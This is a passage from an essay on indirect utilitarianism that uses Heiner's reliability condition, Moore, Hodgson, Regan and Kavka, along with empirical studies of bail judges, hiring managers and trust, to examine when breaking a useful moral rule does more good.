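Suppose Leila is a pharmacist whose rule is never to hand over a strong painkiller without a prescription. Over the years, 100 people ask her to break it. Five are in real need and cannot reach a doctor, so *p* is 0.05. The other 95 would be worse off with the drug. Leila is a good judge of people. She would help 90% of those in real need (*r* = 0.9) and give in to only 10% of the others (*w* = 0.1). Suppose also that each right exception does one unit of good and each wrong one does one unit of harm.

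On average, Leila makes 4.5 right exceptions, gaining 4.5 units, and 9.5 wrong ones, losing 9.5, so she would have done 5 units better by always refusing. Her reliability ratio is 9, and she needs more than 19 because ordinary cases are 19 times as common as true exceptions. Although she judges nine cases in ten correctly, she should have refused about two in three of the people she gives the drug to. To do better than always refusing, she would have to cut *w* from 10% to below 4.7%.

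Leila may err because the evidence misleads her, as when a healthy customer tells a convincing story, or because she misreads good evidence. Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, sets out Heiner's way of combining these two sources of error. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases of each kind, and Leila reads it correctly 90% of the time. Her overall *r* is then 0.82 and her *w* is 0.18, so her reliability ratio falls from 9 to about 4.6. More detailed evidence is usually better, but it is harder to read. Heiner showed that, under certain conditions, overall reliability first rises and then falls as the information gets richer. It peaks after the point where people begin to make mistakes, so someone who uses only the information she can read perfectly uses too little.

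The best rule may be an action that does fairly well in every situation, rather than the one that is usually right. Langlois adds such an action in a 1991 paper with Thomas Miceli. For example, a teacher hears excuses for late work, some honest and some invented. The right response, whether an extension or a refusal, is worth 3 units, and the wrong one is worth nothing. Giving everyone two late days a term, no questions asked, is worth 2 units in either case. If half the excuses are honest and the teacher judges them correctly 60% of the time, judging each excuse yields 1.8 units on average, always granting extensions yields 1.5, and the late days yield 2. If the teacher judged correctly 90% of the time, judging each excuse would yield 2.7 and would be the best policy.

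### What high stakes change

The stakes affect Heiner's condition only through the ratio of the gain from a right exception, *g*, to the loss from a wrong one, *l*. If we multiply both by 1,000, Leila's loss from judging each case grows from 5 units to 5,000, so choosing the right policy matters more, but the same policy is still the right one. Under this condition, then, high stakes alone don't justify a firm rule, although people often defend firm rules by saying that too much is at stake to rely on anyone's judgement.

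The table shows how Leila does under different assumptions. The unit is the loss from one wrong exception.

| Gain from a right exception | True exceptions per 100 cases | Wrongly breaks the rule in | Her *r*/*w* | *r*/*w* she needs | Result per 100 cases, compared with always keeping the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 10% of ordinary cases | 9 | 19 | −5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10% of ordinary cases | 9 | 1.9 | +35.5 |
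| 10 | 0.5 | 10% of ordinary cases | 9 | 19.9 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 1% of ordinary cases | 90 | 19 | +3.6 |

In the second row, the customers might be asking for an asthma inhaler. Refusing someone struggling to breathe is far worse than giving an inhaler to someone who does not need it. Leila still makes more wrong exceptions than right ones, but she does much more good than if she made none. This makes it harder to defend an absolute rule by appealing to human error. If keeping a rule would sometimes be disastrous and breaking it needlessly does modest harm, even a poor judge should be free to break it. Defenders of exceptions to a ban on torture reason this way.

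Very large gains tend to be rare, though, and the third row shows what happens if true exceptions are ten times rarer. Leila can also misjudge the size of the gain. If she thinks right exceptions are worth 10 units when they are really worth 2, she gains 9 units, loses 9.5 and never finds out why. A claim that breaking a rule will prevent a catastrophe is especially hard to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the rule had been kept.

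Heiner's condition applies to each kind of exception separately, so Leila can allow exceptions for inhalers and none for painkillers, instead of choosing between an absolute rule and a general permission to use her judgement. The condition also applies to promises. Suppose Nora, who had promised to help a neighbour move house, allowed herself to break a promise whenever something else would do slightly more good. She would gain so little from each right exception that she would need to be an almost perfect judge. An exception for helping someone who is badly hurt is easier to justify, because the gain is large and few people imagine an injury that isn't there.

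The condition determines which policy Leila should adopt, but not what she should do if she has adopted the rule and thinks it conflicts with the good in a particular case.

### Moore's case for never breaking a useful rule

Eighty years before Heiner, G. E. Moore drew a much stricter conclusion from human error. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) admits that breaking an established rule will sometimes be the best thing to do, because no kind of action is best in every case. But he argues that a person can never be justified in thinking that hers is one of those cases.

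Moore argues that if keeping a rule is useful in a large majority of cases, then breaking it in any particular case is probably wrong. A person's own judgement that her case is an exception can hardly outweigh this probability, because we know so little about the effects of our acts and the value of those effects. Her judgement is probably also biased, since the question tends to come up only when she strongly wants something that breaking the rule would give her. He concludes that although some cases call for breaking the rule, "we can never know which those cases are", and so we should never break it.

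Heiner's condition shows that Moore's argument goes too far, because it relies almost entirely on *p* being small. A small *p* is enough to justify always following the rule if a person's judgement is nearly worthless, since *r* and *w* are then about equal and she would be breaking the rule almost at random. But some people can judge some exceptions well. In the last row of the table, Leila makes an exception for only 1% of the customers she should refuse. True exceptions are as rare as before, but when she thinks she has found one, she is right 83% of the time, and she does more good by acting on her judgement.

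Moore also compares probabilities without comparing gains and losses. Suppose that keeping a rule does one unit more good than breaking it in each of 95 cases out of 100, and 100 units less in each of the other five. Keeping the rule is better in a large majority of cases, but always keeping it does 405 units less good than always breaking it. The argument works only for rules that do more good in total, and even then it does not rule out an exception for cases where a great deal depends on breaking them.

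He also argues that even if someone correctly sees that she should break a rule, her example will encourage other people to break it when they should not, because they will notice how her act resembles ordinary wrongdoing and miss how it differs. She will also find it easier to approve of such acts in herself. We can add this to the formula as a loss that comes with every breach, right or wrong. Suppose that Leila hands out inhalers as in the second row of the table, and that each one she gives without a prescription loses 3 units by weakening the rule. Her right exceptions now gain 31.5 units and her wrong ones lose 38, so she should keep the rule after all. She would break even if each breach lost about 2.5 units.

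As Moore says, this argument holds only where an example has some influence. He also claims that society should punish someone who did the right thing by breaking a good rule, because relaxing a penalty encourages imitators far more than one person's example does. However, he limits his advice to rules that are generally useful and generally practised. Where some kinds of theft are normal, he thinks it very doubtful that one person does any good by abstaining. Someone who breaks a bad custom in favour of a better rule sets a good example, so Moore does not tell would-be reformers always to conform.

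### People who may override a rule

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how reliably people spot exceptions. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared the predictions of experts with those of simple formulas. He allowed that an expert can sometimes know better than a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. Psychologists still call such facts broken-leg cases. They are rare, but they easily meet Heiner's condition, because people seldom mistake a healthy leg for a broken one.

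Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the research in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. The standard meta-analysis, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in predicting health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. Most of these studies compared the expert's judgement with the formula's, so they do not show how well people do when they can see the formula's answer and decide whether to depart from it.

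The economists Hoffman, Kahn and Li later studied that situation directly in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), using data from 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, where the typical worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced a test that scored each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers saw the scores but could hire anyone. The economists counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-scoring one went without a job. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

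*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that workers left sooner when managers made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate of exceptions went with about 5% less time in the job. Managers passed over some applicants rated green in favor of applicants with the lower yellow rating. When those green applicants were hired later, they stayed about 8% longer than the yellow applicants who had been preferred to them. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity. The main weakness is that the data do not include job offers, so some managers may have hired a yellow applicant only after the green ones had turned them down.

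Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm estimated these risks and recommended release or detention, and the judge decided. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges detained or set stricter terms for 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain.

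A judge may override the algorithm because she is more lenient in general, which need not be a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. To do this, they had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. They could estimate it because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges released different shares of similar defendants.

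On average, the defendants judges released got into trouble 2.4 percentage points more often than those the algorithm would have released, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70% chose their exceptions no better than chance, which in Heiner's terms is a reliability ratio of 1 or lower.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were about as experienced as their colleagues and made no fewer exceptions, but they paid attention to different things. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more of the low-risk defendants who came before them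 next.

These results suggest that some people should have more freedom to make exceptions than others. Indirect utilitarians can accept this, since they allow the best decision procedure to vary from person to person. But neither experience nor the number of exceptions a judge made distinguished the good judges from the bad ones. To know which group she belonged to, a judge would have needed a record of her past exceptions and how they had turned out, and few people keep such a record of the promises they have broken.

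The evidence from medicine is similar but more mixed. Jason Abaluck and others, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that most departures from guidelines for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were unjustified and that many doctors did no better than chance. But Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines do not fit.

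Discretion helped in a study of environmental inspections in India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with a regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance with pollution limits rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

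This fits Heiner's condition. An unneeded inspection wastes little more than an inspector's time, while a visit to a heavy polluter can do a great deal of good, so the regulator did not need to be very reliable. The regulator also only had to do better than random visits, whereas the bail judges had to beat a formula built from data on thousands of defendants.

The bail and hiring studies may exaggerate how hard ordinary moral rules are to beat, because nobody fitted "keep your promises" to data on the results of promises. But someone deciding whether to break a promise usually has something to gain from breaking it, so their judgment may be more biased than that of a bail judge, who decides about strangers.

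### Bias in one's own favour

Moore mentioned this bias only in passing, but it may be the best reason for keeping firmly to rules. In experiments by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues in the 1990s, pairs of people read the same 27 pages about a real lawsuit over a road accident. One then bargained for the injured person and the other for the driver, and the experimenters rewarded accurate guesses at what the judge had awarded. Those on the injured person's side guessed about $14,500 higher than those on the driver's side. When people learned their side only after reading the documents, 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% when they knew it beforehand. The documents were the same in both cases, but knowing their side while reading changed how people interpreted them.

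Officials can also make exceptions out of self-interest. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, bail judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their old habits after the vote. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the temporary shift did little for public safety.

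In Heiner's condition, self-interest mostly raises *w*. Suppose that a right exception does 3 units of good, a wrong one does 1 unit of harm, and 5 cases in 100 are true exceptions. A person then needs a reliability ratio above 6.3 to make exceptions. Leila's ratio is 9 with strangers, from whom she has nothing to gain. With friends, whose good opinion she wants, she talks herself into more exceptions. She helps 95% of those in real need but also makes exceptions for 30% of the rest, so her ratio falls to 3.2. She should therefore use her judgement with strangers and refuse her friends. More generally, a person might let herself lie to protect somebody else but never to protect herself, even though some of those lies would do more good than harm.

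Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that humans evolved to seize power while sincerely believing they were doing it for the good of their tribe. A young revolutionary may honestly think he would rule better than the corrupt old leaders, but once in power he will behave much as they did. The feeling that a power grab would benefit everyone is therefore poor evidence that it would. Yudkowsky concludes that people do more good by following a rule against cheating to gain power, even when cheating seems to be for the best.

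He applies this to the philosopher's example in which the only way to save five people is to kill one, and the agent knows this for certain. Yudkowsky replies that no human can ever be sure of this, because people who feel certain that they must kill for the greater good are so often wrong. He accepts that killing the one would be right for beings without our bias, so his view is a form of indirect utilitarianism.

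Bias can lead people to keep a rule when they should break it, because some rules are comfortable to keep. A neighbour who hears a child being hit, for example, may be too ready to decide that the rule against interfering in other people's families applies. Bias can also affect which rules people choose to follow. They can reduce this problem by choosing their rules before they know how they stand to gain, much as Babcock's bargainers were fairer when they read the case file before learning which side they were on.

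### The debate over FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw deposits that it could not repay because Alameda had been using them. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. In March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth when FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried denied intending to defraud anyone and appealed.

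He was also the most prominent donor in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. As a student he had met the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and decided to get rich so that he could give the money away. He described himself as a utilitarian. At the trial Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he thought utilitarian justifications for rules against lying and stealing did not work, and believed the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most utility.

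Critics of effective altruism took the case as evidence that its ideas are dangerous. They argued that if clever people are told that only the total good matters, some of them will conclude that they may steal. MacAskill answered within days of the collapse that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. He quoted a warning from his own recent book that calculations that seem to justify doing harm for a good end are almost never correct in practice. If Ellison's account is accurate, both sides have a point. Bankman-Fried knew of the indirect view, rejected it, and then made the kind of mistake it predicts. But a movement that teaches the criterion cannot be sure that its members will also accept the rules.

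Sam Bankman-Fried may not have reasoned his way to fraud at all. Shortly after FTX collapsed, he agreed in messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. In 2024, MacAskill doubted that Bankman-Fried had carefully calculated before committing the crime. He cited research by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who interviewed dozens of executives convicted of white-collar crimes and found that they had rarely weighed costs against benefits. If the same was true of Bankman-Fried, we can learn little about utilitarian reasoning from his case, though a firm habit of leaving other people's money alone would still have prevented the fraud.

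Bankman-Fried may instead have misjudged nothing and simply accepted terrible risks. In an interview in March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he was willing, with some caveats, to keep taking it. After ten rounds the expected amount of good is 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is only about one in 840. The need to guard against errors of judgement gives someone who understands these odds no reason to refuse the bet, because Heiner's condition itself compares expected gains and losses. An act utilitarian who dislikes the bet has to object to maximising expected well-being in this way, or deny that real choices ever offer such odds.

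The case is also weak evidence about how often people are right when they break a rule for the greater good. It is a single breach, and it became famous because it went badly. Nobody has counted the people who broke a similar rule and did good as a result, or those who were tempted to break one but didn't. The bail and hiring studies are better evidence on this question because they include both good and bad exceptions.

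## Promises, trust and threats: gains open only to predictable people

Someone who never misjudged a case would not need the firm rules that Heiner's condition supports. But she could still do less good than a person who simply kept her word, because other people act partly on their predictions of what she will do. Suppose Nora's neighbour is moving house on Saturday and knows that she drops a promise whenever she finds a slightly better use for the morning. He cannot check her judgement, so he will pay a removal firm instead of relying on her, and she cannot undo that cost by choosing well on the day.

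In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977), John Harsanyi, an economist and a leading defender of rule utilitarianism, described two benefits of being able to count on others. People feel secure, which he called the expectation effect, and they take on useful projects that they would otherwise avoid, which he called the incentive effect. He thought philosophers had almost completely neglected both.

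### Would perfect utilitarians believe each other?

D. H. Hodgson developed an extreme version of this argument in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He imagined a society in which everyone accepts act utilitarianism, applies it without error, and knows that everyone else does too. He argued that these people could not make promises or tell one another the truth.

Suppose Ben asks Ann when the last train leaves, and she knows. A true answer does good only if Ben believes it, so Ann has a reason to tell the truth only if she expects him to believe her. Ben knows this, so he has a reason to believe her only if he thinks she expects him to. But she has no grounds to expect this until he has some reason to believe her, and he has no such reason until she expects it. Promises run into the same circle, since much of the good in keeping one comes from the other person having relied on it.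 *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes on the debate, points out that even if Hodgson is right, his argument counts against always living by act utilitarianism, not against its truth.

The American philosopher David Lewis replied to Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). He imagines two perfect act utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. The results are good if they press the same colour and bad if they press different colours. The first presses red and sends the message "I pressed red." By Hodgson's argument, the second has no reason to believe it.

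Lewis asks us to suppose that the second player already believes that the first tells the truth whenever it would be good for others to have true beliefs. The second player then presses red. The first player knows this and does best by telling the truth, so the belief is correct. It is also consistent with both players being rational utilitarians who know this about each other. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that these people can reason only from the premises he wrote into the example.

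In *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, the American philosopher and artist Adrian Piper argues that Lewis begs the question by relying on an existing habit of truthfulness, when the problem was how act utilitarians could ever have acquired one. Her objection doesn't rescue Hodgson's claim that truthfulness is impossible among act utilitarians, because Lewis only had to show one consistent way for it to exist. But Piper is right that the habit does not follow from act utilitarianism. It would be just as consistent for everyone to ignore all messages, in which case nobody would have a reason to send a true one.

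Peter Singer, the Australian utilitarian, tried to show in 1972 that perfect utilitarians would have to start trusting each other. If Ben asks Ann which of ten buses goes to the station, there is one true answer and nine false ones. Even if he is as likely to disbelieve her as to believe her, she is more likely to get him onto the right bus by telling the truth. The MIT notes object that this advantage disappears when a question has only two possible answers. Donald Regan, an American philosopher and lawyer, adds a more basic objection in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Singer assumes that Ben will either believe or disbelieve Ann's answer, but Ben may ignore it.

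In practice, people learn to speak from others who mostly tell the truth, so act utilitarians would inherit the habit. Promises are a harder case. An act utilitarian's promise to come would amount to a forecast that they will come unless something better turns up, even after allowing for your disappointment. J. L. Mackie, another critic of Hodgson, accepted in 1973 that promising would play only a limited role in an act-utilitarian society. He thought this no great loss, because promises usually help people with different aims reach a compromise, and utilitarians all share one aim. But Nora's neighbour does not share her aim. He wants his furniture moved, so a commitment is worth more to him than a forecast.

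### When everyone's best act is not the best for the group

Even people who share an aim can fail to achieve it. In Regan's main example, Whiff and Poof each have a button and cannot influence each other's choice. The table shows how much good results from each combination of their choices.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

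If neither pushes, the result is 6 when it could have been 10. Both still act rightly by the act-utilitarian standard, because either of them would have reduced the total to 0 by pushing alone. They also act rightly if both push. So everyone in a group can do what act utilitarianism requires and still miss the best result. An agreement to push doesn't necessarily help, because if Poof is going to ignore it, Whiff does best by ignoring it too.

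Harsanyi's voting example has the same structure on a larger scale. A thousand voters all favour a very desirable measure, but it will pass only if they all vote. Voting takes each of them a little time, and they cannot communicate. Harsanyi thought an act utilitarian would vote only if she was reasonably sure that the other 999 would, so the measure would probably fail. Rule utilitarians would see that "vote" is a better rule for everyone than "stay at home," so they would all vote and the measure would pass.

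The 2014 blog post *Consequentialism and voting* gives an example in which a measure passes only if all 1,000 people vote for it. Each vote lowers total utility by one unit, and passing the measure raises it by 2,000. If the other 999 all vote, one more vote turns a loss of 999 into a gain of 1,000, a difference of 1,999 units. Otherwise it loses one unit. An act utilitarian should therefore vote if the chance that all the others will is more than 1 in 2,000, which is far short of being reasonably sure.

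However, Harsanyi's example works only if the rule followers are almost perfectly reliable. If each of the other 999 independently has a 99.5% chance of voting, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 150, and she should vote. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 1 in 23,000, and she should stay at home. Rule followers do badly in both cases, since they nearly always lose close to 1,000 units and gain nothing. They do better than people who all stay at home only if the chance that everyone turns up is at least about one half.

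Harsanyi's point holds when reliability is perfect. If nobody voted last time, an act utilitarian who takes that as evidence of what the others will do will stay at home again. So will the rest, although they all want the measure and would vote if the others did. A group with a firm rule of voting would be 1,000 units better off.

Regan's theory, cooperative utilitarianism, is meant to combine the strengths of both approaches. Each person should first be willing to join others in doing the most good, and then find out who else is willing and understands the situation. She should work out how everyone outside that group will behave, identify the group's best plan given that behaviour, and do her part in it. Suppose that ten of Harsanyi's thousand voters do not care about the measure and will stay at home. If the other 990 followed the rule regardless, they would waste 990 units. Cooperators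 who knew about the ten would stay at home too. If all thousand were willing and knew it, they would all vote.

The weak point is that people must find out who is willing, and Harsanyi's voters cannot because they cannot communicate. But Regan also proves that a theory cannot guarantee the best result for every group that follows it if it only tells each person which act to do, as act and rule utilitarianism do. His own theory can, because it also requires people to look for partners in a certain way. However, he counts only the consequences of the resulting acts, not other effects of the procedure, such as the time it takes.

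An indirect utilitarian could adopt Regan's steps as a decision procedure for such cases, since people who used them would often do more good. Whiff and Poof would still do nothing wrong by the criterion if they both failed to push. Regan takes this as a reason to change the criterion, but someone who thinks a criterion only has to assess individual acts can accept the result.

### The best plan beforehand and the best act afterwards

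Whiff and Poof want the same thing, but when people want different things, a perfectly informed and benevolent agent can lose even more by always choosing the best act. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan can be best when a government makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if the government has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency.

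One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to live.

| Where families build | What the government then does | Good for the families | Good for everyone else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On high ground | Nothing | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| On the flood plain | Builds levees | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| On the flood plain | Refuses to build levees | 10 | 30 | 40 |

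The best plan is to announce that there will be no levees. Families who believe the announcement expect 50 on high ground and 10 on the plain, so they build on high ground, for a total of 100. But once there are houses on the plain, building levees gives a total of 70 and refusing gives 40, so a government that always does the most good will build them. The families know this, expect 60 on the plain instead of 50 on high ground, and build on the plain. The government ends up with 70 even though it makes no mistake at any point. A government that everyone knew would stick to its plan would get 100, and it would never have to leave anyone unprotected from floods because no one would build on the plain.

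An act-utilitarian government can keep people from building on the flood plain in two ways. It can make building there illegal, as Kydland and Prescott suggest, since passing that law would be the act that does the most good. Or it can build a reputation for refusing levees. Refusing them to one town loses 30 units, but each later town that builds on high ground as a result gains 30, so the refusal does more good than harm if it convinces more than one town.

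Hodgson denied that a known act utilitarian could build a reputation like this. He imagined a dictator, whom Regan calls Rex, who punishes crimes only to deter later ones. Suppose there will be exactly 50 opportunities to commit a crime. Rex will not punish a crime at the fiftieth, because there is nothing left to deter. Everyone knows this, so punishing a crime at the forty-ninth cannot make anyone expect punishment at the fiftieth, and Rex will not punish at the forty-ninth either. The same reasoning applies back to the first, so criminals can act without fear of punishment.

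Regan replies that Hodgson has assumed what he needed to prove. The argument works only if potential criminals will go on expecting no punishment no matter what Rex does. If their expectations cannot change, punishment is pointless, and act utilitarianism is right to forbid it. If their expectations can change, Rex may deter the next crime by punishing this one. In real life nobody can identify the last opportunity to punish, so Rex can truthfully announce that he is an act utilitarian who will punish crimes because doing so maintains the threat. But if he has rarely punished anyone, a single punishment may change expectations too little to be worth the suffering. The same will be true the next time, so he may never establish the threat.

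### The robber and the retaliator

Reputation doesn't help someone who faces a threat only once. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being unable to respond sensibly to threats can be an advantage. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* illustrates this with an example. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe and hands over the gold. The police will arrive in fifteen minutes. Even if the man does as he is told, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that they cannot identify his car.

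The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and would like him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to go on. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police come. Parfit admits that the drugged man might hurt himself or his children, but the man has no gun, and the risk is small compared with the danger he has escaped. So it can be rational to make oneself irrational, and the best disposition to have for those fifteen minutes is one that may lead to bad acts.

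In Parfit's example, things will probably turn out well even if the man behaves absurdly. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), by the American philosopher Gregory Kavka, describes a starker case in which a country can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Retaliation would kill huge numbers of innocent people and do no good, because the attack would already have happened.

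Suppose that an attack would kill 100 million people and retaliation would kill another 100 million. Without the intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 10%, so the expected number of deaths is 10 million. With it, the chance is 1%, and the expected number is 2 million. Forming the intention therefore saves 8 million lives on average. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating kills another 100 million people and saves nobody.

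Kavka reaches the strange conclusion that it can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do. Yet he argues that a rational and good person may be unable to intend to retaliate, because she knows that when the time came she would see overwhelming reasons not to. To protect her country, she would have to corrupt herself by becoming the kind of person who would retaliate.

A government that refuses to build levees can at least hope to influence the next town. Retaliation brings no later benefit, so it is the purest kind of divergence case. Such cases are rare because, on these numbers, the intention to retaliate is justified only if it at least halves the chance of an attack and the enemy knows about it. A perfect bluff would be better still, with an expected 1 million deaths, but Kavka stipulates that only a real intention will work.

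### Whom people trust

These arguments all depend on other people noticing whether someone sticks to rules and treating that person accordingly. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested this in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016). In five studies, participants learned how other people had answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants rated those who refused to sacrifice one person as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them with more money in a game in which the partner could keep it.

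Utilitarianism includes both a willingness to sacrifice one person for five and an impartial concern for everyone's well-being, which many non-utilitarians admire. In 2018 Everett and colleagues compared the two in four studies with 2,086 participants. Participants again trusted people who rejected harming some to save others. They also preferred friends and spouses who put their own family and friends ahead of the greater good, but had no such preference for political leaders.

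In the largest test, *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis* (2021), Everett and colleagues asked 23,929 people in 22 countries about leaders who had taken a position on a dilemma from the Covid-19 pandemic. Some dilemmas were about harming some people to save more, such as by giving younger patients priority for scarce ventilators. Others were about impartial concern, such as whether a country should keep its medicines for its own citizens or send them wherever they would do most good. Participants said how much they trusted the leaders, or voted on which leader should control a charitable donation that the leader could embezzle. On both measures, people put less trust in leaders who accepted harming some to save more, and more trust in leaders who favoured impartial concern.

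This is encouraging for indirect utilitarians. A person who cares about everyone equally but firmly refuses to harm some to help others seems to earn the most trust as a leader, and Eggleston expects indirect utilitarianism to recommend a character close to this. As a friend, she would do better to be partial.

Other studies help explain the loss of trust. Martin Turpin and colleagues, in *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (2021), found that participants saw people who sacrificed one person to save five as less predictable as well as less moral. When the researchers made these people seem more predictable, participants no longer preferred those who refused. The arguments about promises and threats depend on predictability having this kind of effect.

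In a later reexamination, *Deontologists Are Not Always Trusted over Utilitarians* (2023), Dries Bostyn, Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and Arne Roets varied the details of the dilemmas, such as whether the harm was fatal and whether it came from acting or failing to act. Some details mattered, but the participants' own views mattered much more. Both those who accepted the sacrifice and those who rejected it trusted people who agreed with them. If so, how much trust utilitarians lose depends largely on how many other people are utilitarians.

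People's trust may also be misplaced. In 2018 Valerio Capraro and colleagues found that people who refuse to sacrifice one person to save many behave less generously in economic games than others expect. In all of these studies, participants also judged strangers by their opinion about an unusual case. Friends and colleagues, who know whether a person has kept her word for ten years, have better evidence and may care less about what she would do in the footbridge case.

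### Exceptions that nobody discovers

Trust depends on what other people believe, and they cannot react to a broken promise they never find out about. So it seems that a careful act utilitarian could keep her promises whenever anyone would notice, break them in secret whenever that did more good, and still enjoy all the benefits of a good reputation.

Secrets often last. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that in normal times only about a third of frauds at large American companies are ever detected. The estimate comes from comparing former clients of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen with other companies. After the firm collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny, and more of their frauds came to light. People are also poor at spotting lies as they hear them. A 2006 review by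 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people can tell lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

A secret exception can still be a bad bet, because being discovered may lose much more than the exception gains. If discovery has a one in three chance and would destroy 300 units of trust, the exception has to gain more than 100 units to be worthwhile. Nora's slightly better Saturday does not gain that much. Small risks also add up. Someone who makes twenty secret exceptions, each with a 5% chance of discovery, has a 64% chance of being discovered at least once, which may well lead people to doubt her other promises.

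People may also detect a disposition to cheat without discovering any cheating. In a study published in 1993 by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, strangers talked for half an hour and then played a game in which each could cheat the other anonymously. Players whom others predicted would cheat did so roughly twice as often as players in general. The predictions were far from perfect, but accurate enough that someone who would cheat whenever it was safe could lose opportunities without ever knowing why.

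A more serious problem arises when many people reason in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 dying people each ask a friend to carry out a wish, and that the friend's promise to do so gives each of them 10 units of comfort. After the death nobody else will know about the promise, and the friend could do 3 units more good by using the money differently. If one friend breaks her promise while the rest keep theirs, she does 3 more units of good and harms nobody's trust. But if people know that everyone in her position would break such a promise, even though each breach is secret, the dying get no comfort from it, and the total is 7,000 units lower than if everyone kept their promises.

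In a passage that Piper quotes in *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation*, Sidgwick wrote that in a society of enlightened utilitarians nobody could justify a false statement while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to make one. The speaker would have no reason to think that they would act differently. This argument applies only to such societies. Where most people keep their promises for other reasons, a single secret utilitarian can rely on their honesty while making exceptions for himself. Sidgwick accepted that secrecy could sometimes make an act right that would otherwise be wrong.

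So if a woman is sure that nobody will ever know she broke her promise to a dying friend, and the people around her do not reason as she does, other people's trust gives her no reason to keep it. Any utilitarian reason to keep it must be that she may be wrong about the secrecy or about the good the money would do. Only she can judge either, and her judgment of both is biased if she would like the money to go elsewhere.

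## Choosing proxy goals and revising them

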